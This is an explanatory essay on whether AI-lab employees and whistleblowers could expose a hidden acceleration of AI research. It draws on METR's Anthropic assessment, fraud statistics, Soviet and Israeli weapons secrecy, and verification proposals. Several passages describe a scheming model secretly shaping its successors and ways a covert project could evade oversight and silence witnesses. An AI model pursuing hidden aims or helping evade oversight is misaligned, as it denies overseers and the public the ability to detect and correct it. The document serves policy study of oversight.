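# Employees and whistleblowers as the early warning of a hidden AI acceleration

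## What a hidden acceleration is and who could see it

Companies that build artificial intelligence increasingly use their models to help develop new ones. The models write code, run experiments and help analyse the results. If the next model is better at research, the one after it arrives sooner. An *intelligence explosion* occurs when this feedback loop makes AI progress faster and faster.

Nobody knows whether the loop would keep speeding up. Each round would have to make the next one quicker, and slow experiments, scarce chips or the need for human checking could prevent that. A *hidden acceleration* is a large speed-up inside a company in AI progress that outsiders, including most of government, do not know about. Even one well short of an explosion would matter a great deal to governments and the public, because governments would go on making laws, budgets and defence plans around the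 models they can see while the company worked with something much stronger.

### A speed-up made of software

AI progress draws on computing power and on the methods that turn it into capable models. More computing power is hard to hide because a company that wants ten times as much has to buy chips, put up buildings and find a grid connection, and suppliers, utilities and anyone with satellite images can see this happening. A better training method is harder to detect from outside because it is a change to code that runs on existing machines. If AI systems found many such improvements in quick succession, progress could speed up without any visible change to the data centres.

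Some evidence that the pace can change in this way comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change,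 and they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

That finding is about the change of pace and does not mean that chips had stopped mattering. A doubling is also far short of an explosion. No one has yet observed a speed-up from software alone, because the leading developers are adding computing power at the same time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it could not attribute the whole rise in experiments per researcher to AI, because its supply of computing power has also grown a lot since 2025.

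### Why the first signs would lie inside the company

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. A company can put a model to work on its own research as soon as the model is good enough to help, which can be months before customers get it. Outsiders cannot test a model they have never been given, and even a released model reveals little about how much it helped its makers. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from within the companies.

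It has also become harder for outsiders to see what developers are doing. The score on a Stanford index of how open developers are about their models fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to Axios' April 2026 column *Behind the Curtain*.

The people best placed to notice a hidden acceleration are *insiders*, meaning current or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of the company's work. They use the unreleased models, see the internal test scores, and notice when a job that took a month last year takes a day.

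### How far the automation has gone

Most of what the public knows about this comes from the developers, who began to publish regular figures only in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised.

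On that scale, "leads" means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output, as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper adds that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it. On the same scale, AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the research, though Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of what the company measured. About 30,000 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

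The share of code that models write is higher, and people quote it most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. But the share is hard to interpret. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that it was "pretty much 100%" at Anthropic, while the company's own figure in the early summer was about 80%. Either Cherny was rounding up or he and the company were counting different things.

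AI can also write a large share of a company's code without greatly speeding up its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company compared this to Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 20%, the work would go only five times as fast. To go much faster, the company has to automate the rest or stop reviewing the code.

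OpenAI's figures suggest the same. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Long Yue (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, reports from the same publication that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. That figure counts running time, which is not the same as useful work. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

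Companies disclose all these numbers voluntarily and choose the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public sentence was not false, but it gave readers a rather different idea of how close the company was to a factor of two than the private version did.

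### The gap between the best model and the best public one

The *internal-public gap* is the difference, measured in capability or months, between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the AI Futures Notes newsletter, dates the first internal use of Mythos to 24 February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that the model was too good at breaking into software for general release, and offered it at first to just over 40 organisations so they could fix their systems. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's staff therefore had access to a model of this class fifteen weeks before the public did.

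Mythos was not a hidden acceleration, because from April on anyone who read the news knew that the model existed and roughly why it was dangerous. But the case shows that a gap of several months can open at a leading developer for ordinary and even commendable reasons. The same post lists other gaps, which governments caused: the United States placed export controls on Fable to delay its deployment, and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from public release. In such cases some officials know about the model. The post argues that caution about release widens the gap while internal research continues at full speed, and it recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It acknowledges that early release makes misuse easier in the short term.

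People disagree about how wide the gap could grow. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion happen, and public models lag months behind the company's internal ones.

### What a company could do with a hidden lead

The fullest early treatment of the danger is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It argues that skilled AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so automating their work is the most valuable use of a strong model. The first company to do this gets better models, which automate more research and further extend its lead. Selling access to its best model may then be worth less than keeping it from competitors, so the company may cut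 back on public releases.

Apollo Research sees two dangers in a hidden acceleration. The first is loss of control. A model that secretly pursues its own aims could do the research that shapes its successors, with nobody outside the company in a position to notice. The second is a build-up of power. According to Apollo's summary, a company that went through an internal intelligence explosion could gain economic and political power "entirely undetected to outside observers", and might come to rival states in its ability to analyse and plan. If the company also had no internal checks, a small group or even one person could use the models to attempt a coup. Among other things, Apollo recommends that companies test models for scheming before internal use, limit who may use them, and share information about them with government agencies. It also proposes emergency plans with governments, which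 a serious incident report or a whistleblower could trigger.

This argument is based on incentives, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders knew little about internal deployment when it was written. Events since then have partly supported the argument. The automation it predicted has arrived, and Mythos stayed internal for months. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also started publishing figures on their internal use of AI, and Anthropic released a Mythos-class model within four months, so the general retreat from public release has not happened so far.

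### Four ways for an insider's knowledge to get out

The law and listeners treat some kinds of speaking up about an AI company very differently from others, though people tend to call anyone who speaks up a whistleblower. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The report is a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids the employer from punishing the person for it.

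A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure, usually made anonymously to the press. The leaker may want to warn the public, take revenge or move a share price. Anonymity protects the source but makes the story harder to check.

Someone who resigns in public gives the warning under their own name and risks their career, but often has to leave out the details that would prove it. Confidentiality terms may forbid sharing those details, and so may a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise the company.

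Unlike a whistleblower, an employee who answers an inspector's questions doesn't have to decide to come forward, because the company has agreed to the interview. METR held about fifteen such interviews at Anthropic and could compare the answers with internal data. In return, it gave up some control over what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

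### What has to go right for staff to work as an alarm

A warning from staff helps only if someone knows about the acceleration, understands what it means and speaks up, and if others believe the warning while there is still time to act.

Knowing is the condition a company can most easily influence. It can practise *compartmentalisation*, dividing a project so that each person knows only what their own work requires. Automation may have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if agents take over work that used to require a team.

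A person can also see the signs and misread them. A researcher may notice that experiments finish sooner without realising that the whole company has sped up. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An employee in that state can't give much warning of an acceleration, even from inside the company.

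An employee who speaks out may lose *unvested equity* (company shares or options that are forfeited on leaving or dismissal before a set date), friends and a place in the field. Someone is more likely to speak out when more people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is about 18% with ten such people and about 87% with a hundred. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because colleagues share an employer, a contract and often a belief that the work is worth doing, so what silences one of them may silence them all.

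Insiders need evidence to be believed, but they are usually not allowed to take the best evidence out of the company. Officials also need a way to tell a real acceleration from the usual excitement about a new model.

Delay also matters more when AI progress speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year used to bring, and in an actual intelligence explosion it would allow far more.

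Each condition depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all five will succeed only about a third of the time. People disagree about insiders largely because they expect different steps to fail. Some think staff are the best warning available, because they see the evidence first and there are enough of them that somebody will talk. Others think a company could keep a large acceleration secret despite its staff, because few would need to know and those few would have strong reasons to keep quiet. A third group would rather not depend on anyone's courage and wants to rely mainly on compulsory reporting and outside inspectors, including *embedded evaluators*, who work inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee.

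## The case that staff are the most reliable early warning

People who would rely on staff to raise the alarm argue that every other source would be less reliable, because the evidence of a hidden acceleration would be inside the company and would mean little to anyone who didn't work there. They accept that employees often keep quiet and sometimes misread what they see.

Nobody has yet exposed a hidden acceleration at an AI company, so the evidence for this view comes from other fields, mainly corporate fraud and secret weapons programmes. Researchers have also worked out how governments could use staff to check compliance with future agreements on AI.

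### Why outside signs are hard to read

A government that suspects a secret nuclear programme can look for uranium mines, enrichment plants and unusual purchases, but AI research leaves much less to look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. The paper notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. It cites an estimate that around half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides.

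Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers also have to test them at full scale, which takes far more chips. A secret laboratory would struggle to hide that many chips. People already know that a large AI company has them, but outsiders can't see how it uses them.

Training a new model and running a finished one put different loads on the chips, so an observer with good measurements of power use might tell the two apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats this only as a supplementary check, because it is too coarse to show what kind of training or use is going on. It would help even less with a hidden acceleration, because an AI agent writing research code and a chatbot answering a customer are both finished models producing text. If a company moved a third of its chips from serving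 customers to running research agents, satellite images would show the same buildings and the electricity bill might barely change.

Commercial signs are ambiguous too. Customers might run into tighter usage limits, and investors might notice that revenue no longer keeps up with the number of chips. But a company with too few chips for its customers could show some of the same signs. A hiring freeze among engineers could mean that AI now does their work, or that money is tight.

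An employee who works with the internal models every day can often settle such questions without investigating. Even METR, an outside evaluator, went inside Anthropic for its evidence.

Different employees also see different parts of the same activity. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about a large undeclared AI project, including the researchers, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the computing clusters. If the company had also hidden the data centre, builders, suppliers and people in finance and procurement would know something too. The company would need all these people to stay quiet.

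### What employees contribute to the discovery of fraud

Corporate fraud offers the best statistics on how outsiders learn what a company wants to hide. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. It kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed those that looked frivolous, such as suits dismissed by a court or settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because such suits almost always settle without an admission of guilt.

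For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the discovery. Often it was not the person the press calls the whistleblower. The economists credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for warning Enron's chairman about the accounts.

The companies' own management or boards revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, financial analysts 14%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7%.

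Employees therefore did better at exposing fraud than the auditors and officials whose job includes looking for it, but they exposed only one in six of these cases. Their true share may be higher, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors credited with the discovery.

They attribute the employees' lead to easier access to information. An employee comes across the evidence during ordinary work, while a lawyer or a short seller has to go looking for it. In their statistical model, groups with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Defenders make the same argument about AI staff, and the study gives it some support.

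However, when the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the advantage of inside access was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the media's share rose to almost a quarter. Outsiders stand to gain enough from the biggest scandals to investigate them. A hidden acceleration would be a very big story, so journalists and rival companies would have good reason to investigate it too. But they might find little, because AI companies have no duty to publish details of their research comparable to the duty that makes fraudulent companies publish accounts outsiders can scrutinize.

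#### The effect of rewards

Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards matter especially in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample (7 of 17), compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries (19 of 135).

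The difference is statistically significant, though 17 cases is a small number. It held when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the government regulates each industry and how many layers of management its companies have. They found no sign that rewards attract false accusations, since frivolous suits made up a smaller share of suits in healthcare than elsewhere.

Three settled cases in the sample brought the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. Most employees had no prospect of such a reward. Among whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

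An AI company that hid the pace of its research would not normally be defrauding the government, so the False Claims Act would offer its staff no reward for reporting it. The healthcare result shows what a reward designed for this kind of concealment might achieve.

#### A higher estimate

Employees play a larger part in a second source, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. The report covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds. Some of the anonymous tips, which made up 14% of all tips, probably came from employees as well.

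Part of the gap between 17% and 24% comes from what the two sources count. ACFE studies occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves at their employer's expense, so the employer usually wants to know about it. Whistleblowers who didn't use a hotline or a similar channel most often told their direct supervisor first. Once a fraud had come to light, the news went to management in 64% of cases and to the media in 1%.

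In the shareholder lawsuits, management itself was accused. A company that hides an acceleration is much closer to this situation, because the people an employee would normally report to already know and have decided to say nothing. The lower figure is therefore the better guide for AI.

Neither figure applies directly to a hidden AI acceleration. An employee who finds forged invoices knows something is wrong, but speeding up research is not in itself an offence, and an AI researcher may see a sudden acceleration as the success everyone has been working towards.

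### Two secret weapons programmes

A fraud may involve only a handful of people. Secret state programmes such as the Manhattan Project can involve many thousands, so they are closer in size to a large AI company.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids developing or producing such weapons. A year later it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide a new weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities.

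Accounts of Biopreparat's staff numbers differ. Grey Dynamics' *Sons of Biopreparat* gives 30,000 employees, while *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's 2001 obituary in the *Guardian*, mentions several thousand scientists and technicians who developed potential weapons. Both may be right, since Biopreparat also did genuine civilian work.

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Western governments were suspicious. The United States repeatedly asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

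In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, now better known as Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and could describe the programme in much more detail.

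Biopreparat is one of the strongest examples for the insider view. Two rich and suspicious governments, with satellites and spies, had underestimated the programme by a factor of ten until one insider told them about it. But by then it was sixteen years old, and thousands of people had worked there without alerting the West to its true scale.

Part of the reason is that managers gave most of them a cover story, which varied with their clearance. Staff at the lowest level were told that their institute did civilian work. Those above them were told that it was developing defences against biological attack, and only a small top group officially learned that the aim was to build weapons. At Vector, the institute that studied viruses, about 30 of 4,200 employees had the highest clearance.

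Many others probably guessed what the work was for. One leading scientist in the programme later said, in effect, that only a baby could have failed to understand it. Even people who knew for certain did not necessarily speak up. After Britain and the United States confronted Moscow with Pasechnik's information in 1990, Alibek carried the programme's false denial to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, and he did not defect until two years later.

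The defectors did not expose everything, either. When the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies described the programme, its larger, military part was still unknown to outsiders, at least in the open literature. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as writing that outsiders do not know what three military facilities have been doing since 1992.

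Israel's nuclear programme is the other standard example. Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s. American inspectors visited during the 1960s and never found the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. Mordechai Vanunu worked at the site as a technician for about nine years and secretly took some 60 photographs before he left in 1985. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published his account. Experts who examined his evidence for the paper concluded that Israel might have built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

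Vanunu revealed what visiting inspectors had missed, and his photographs allowed experts to check his account. But his disclosure came far too late to serve as an early warning. American intelligence had believed since at least the mid-1970s that Israel had the bomb, and Vanunu's evidence mainly showed the public how large the arsenal had become.

### How a verifier could question staff

Pasechnik and Vanunu both had to leave their countries to find someone who would listen. Recent proposals on AI would instead have someone go to the staff to hear what they know.

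Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that countries could use to verify that others were keeping an agreement on large-scale AI, by which they mean the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Three layers are technical and use the chips themselves or devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence services.

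The technical layers need much more research before anyone could trust them. The layers that rely on people could start sooner because they need no new technology. They would also help protect the technical layers, since a country that wanted to tamper with its chips would need staff to do it, and any of those staff might report it.

The whistleblower programme has to solve a practical problem. A government or company that is determined to keep a secret can film its employees at their desks and tamper with their computers, so an encrypted message may not be a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues therefore want people to report in person, in a building that the verifier controls. The scheme would work roughly like this:

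1. The employer and the verifier agree on what staff may disclose. Employees may describe a possible violation and say where to look for proof, but they may not hand over models, data or code.
2. The employer regularly sends all the relevant employees to the building, and every visit lasts equally long. Someone who reports a violation then looks no different from a colleague who has nothing to report.
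3. The employer loads some of its declarations onto a computer there, such as its training code and the way it divided computing power among projects. Employees read the parts that concern their own work. Both sides have a representative in the room, but neither can see the screen.
4. The verifier copies only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. With it the verifier can confirm that the employer made the same declarations elsewhere, without learning what they contain.
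5. In a private interview, each employee tells the verifier whether the declarations match what they know.

This design lets employees expose a violation they don't know about. Suppose a company had to declare its most capable model. An engineer who used a better one every day would know the declaration was false, even with no idea how fast the company as a whole was moving. This would partly make up for staff no longer being able to follow what their own AI agents are doing.

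An employer might try to send a hand-picked group. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the number of people is plausible for the work. Any impostor would also have a chance to confess. For the largest suppliers, with around 100,000 employees each, Baker and colleagues accept that the visits would have to focus on the most relevant staff.

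They suggest offering cash rewards and asylum or refugee status to encourage people to speak. The verifier could pay only after independently confirming an allegation, so that no one would profit from inventing one.

Scher considers a harder case, in which the verifier doesn't know that a project exists and so cannot ask anyone to send its staff. The paper recommends secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the SEC, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

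Officials would also interview researchers with the relevant skills to find out whether they had done forbidden work since the ban began. A researcher's home country might supervise the interview to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Intelligence agencies would cultivate human sources, including people close to the researchers, and watch for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

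Of the 28 methods in the paper, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at finding covert projects. This ranking is an informal judgement, since nobody has tried any of the methods on a secret AI project. For organisations the authorities already know about, Scher prefers automated checks, such as AI systems that review the code. An AI company with a hidden acceleration would fall into this group, because its existence and its chips are public and only the pace of its work is secret. Scher therefore supports the claim that staff are the most reliable early warning less directly than the ranking suggests.

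#### Limits that the proposals acknowledge

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A violator could confine the work to a small group of carefully chosen people and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards and protection would always overcome such a serious effort. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they work only if accomplices cannot lie convincingly, and Scher notes that scientists have not found lie detectors reliable for screening.

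Automation would make it easier to keep the group small. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers publicly listed for some earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers compiled these lists differently, but each project clearly had hundreds of potential witnesses. Later projects may have far fewer. Scher writes that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need computing power but no human experts.

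This is a serious problem for the insider view, because the warning system would weaken as the acceleration grew. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would remain, including the organisation's leaders, the staff who maintain the data centres and those who oversee the AI systems. They also suggest that AI workers could be trained to report violations. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about it.

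Both papers also assume that governments have agreed on rules and appointed a verifier to check compliance. If an AI company has broken none of these rules, its staff would have no violation to report.

### The secrets that nobody exposed

All the frauds and weapons programmes above were exposed, which makes insiders look more dependable than they are. To judge their reliability, one also needs to know how many such secrets were kept.

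*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists all began to examine them closely. This scrutiny turned up three times as much fraud as at companies that had used other auditors, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, about two thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. The real share may be higher, because even close scrutiny misses some fraud. The share that comes to light ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on how the economists measured misconduct.

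In the earlier study, employees set off the discovery of 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If those 216 were only a third of the total, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds of this kind. The calculation is rough because the two studies define fraud slightly differently, but it suggests that a government should not be much reassured when a company's staff are silent.

Defenders can fairly reply that the undetected frauds also escaped auditors, regulators and journalists. Even if staff rarely raise the alarm, they can still be a better source of warning than the alternatives. Defenders can add that a fraud may be visible to only a few accountants, whereas a large acceleration would change the daily work of most research staff, unless the company took care to hide it from them.

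The comparison with other sources is weaker evidence for employees than it looks, because employees came first when the professional watchdogs were weak, and the order changed once the law strengthened those watchdogs. In the early 2000s the United States made auditors more independent of the companies they check and gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that, of the cases management had not revealed itself, auditors revealed 6% before the main reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and 24% after it, a statistically significant rise. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the same law strengthened their protection against dismissal. This fall does not show that fewer employees spoke up, because only 38 cases came after the reform and a rise in one group's share necessarily lowers the others'.

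### Whether staff would speak early enough

A reliable warning is of limited use if it comes late. The median fraud in ACFE's sample had run for 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median was the same for frauds revealed by a tip. It was 7 months for frauds detected by automated transaction monitoring and 6 for those detected by surveillance. Such delays would do more harm during an acceleration, and the warnings about Biopreparat and Dimona took much longer than 12 months.

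Defenders point out that the Soviet comparison is unfair to AI employees. Pasechnik could not resign and call a journalist, and he had to wait for a trip abroad to escape. Someone at an AI company in California can contact a reporter or an official on the day they become worried. They may face serious personal consequences, but far less severe ones than a Soviet defector risked.

Good reporting channels may also shorten the delay. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal mechanism and 17 months at those without one. Hotlines probably don't explain the whole difference, because well-run organisations are more likely to have them and may also catch fraud faster for other reasons.

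The regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose would go further, because employees would no longer have to decide when to come forward. With visits every three months, anyone willing to talk could do so safely within three months of noticing something. But this reply changes the defenders' claim, because the early warning would then come from staff together with an outside body that can summon and protect them. Without such a body, the warning comes only when someone decides that speaking is worth the risk, which took sixteen years at Biopreparat.

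## The case that an acceleration could be kept secret despite staff

An intelligence explosion might take less than a year, in which case a company that wanted to hide it would need its staff to keep quiet only for months. The true scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, stayed hidden for sixteen years. Two essays from 2025 argue that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret.

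Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Caleb Parikh, who led the grantmaking organisation EA Funds at the time, posted the other essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name calebp.

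Kokotajlo expects secrecy unless something prevents it. Parikh considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". In their essays, both argue mainly from incentives, offer little data, and say they are guessing in places.

### A secret among a few dozen people

Kokotajlo sees a good chance that a company will train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, meaning an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He argues that for the first few months, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know. The leaders would try to prolong this period while they used the system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

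Kokotajlo estimates that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it internally. He calls this a guess and gives no data for it. The gap was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first used internally in late February 2026 and announced in April, about two months later at most. One model is a weak test of the estimate, especially since Anthropic chose to announce it long before releasing anything similar to the public.

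Kokotajlo expects companies to tighten security and compartmentalise more. He also argues that AGI would let research continue with fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly and Maven needed. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Maven was its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Both reached the press in 2018 and drew protests from Google employees. Someone who relies on staff for early warning could cite them as precedents, so Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on automation reducing the number of people who know about the acceleration.

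Secrecy would also leave very few people to catch mistakes. Kokotajlo thinks a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

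### A president who already knows

Kokotajlo predicts that the project's leaders would let the White House in on the secret. He argues that even leaders working against everyone else's interests would do this. If they didn't tell the president and an employee blew the whistle, the president might get scared and shut the project down. So they would go to the president early, say the technology was too dangerous for China to get, and ask for help with security. The president would then be "a fellow conspirator so to speak", and anyone who exposed the project would look like a traitor.

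The White House could also help the company prevent disclosures, or discredit them afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut down the project without the president's approval. The president would lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence and would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each might leak.

If he is right, a whistleblower could bring good evidence to the most powerful official in the country and still fail. The acceleration would remain hidden from Congress, most government agencies and the public.

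The incentives in this argument are plausible, but its conclusion rests on a guess about how one person, the president, would react. A president who learned of the project early might slow it down. But the US government's actions in 2026 give Kokotajlo some support. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the export controls on Claude Fable held back the model's release, and possibly its internal use, but did not delay development.

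Washington also has some habit of listening to people who speak up. A LessWrong user, davekasten, writes in *davekasten's shortform* that Washington has a script for whistleblowers, and that resigning in protest has been a key part of it, especially since the Nixon years. Scher cites a 1973 order from James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. But Schlesinger had been in the job only a few months, and the reports mostly concerned things his predecessors had allowed. A president who had personally approved the secrecy would have much less reason to invite such reports.

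### Motives and money

According to Kokotajlo, leaders would fear a public backlash and would not want to spur their competitors on. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut them down. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders thought Congress might cut off the money if it found out. (A handful of congressional leaders did learn of it in 1944.)

Parikh adds two possible motives for secrecy. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a huge strategic advantage might press the company for secrecy, as governments usually do with large military projects. Or the company might hide its progress from the government, for fear that officials would nationalise it or take control of its models. Kokotajlo's argument about the president applies only if the company and the White House are cooperating. A company hiding its progress from the White House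 would have to worry much more about whistleblowers.

These motives are not new, yet AI companies have mostly built in public. Parikh suggests this is because some founders enjoy releasing products, a famous product attracts recruits, and investors want to see users and revenue. These are serious objections to the idea that a company would become secretive, and he answers some of them better than others.

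Recruits would matter less once AI systems could do more of the work. Customers could keep paying for weaker models, which would be cheaper to run and need less protection. The company could also offer limited access to its best models in an industry such as quantitative finance, where a small gain in intelligence can be worth a lot of money.

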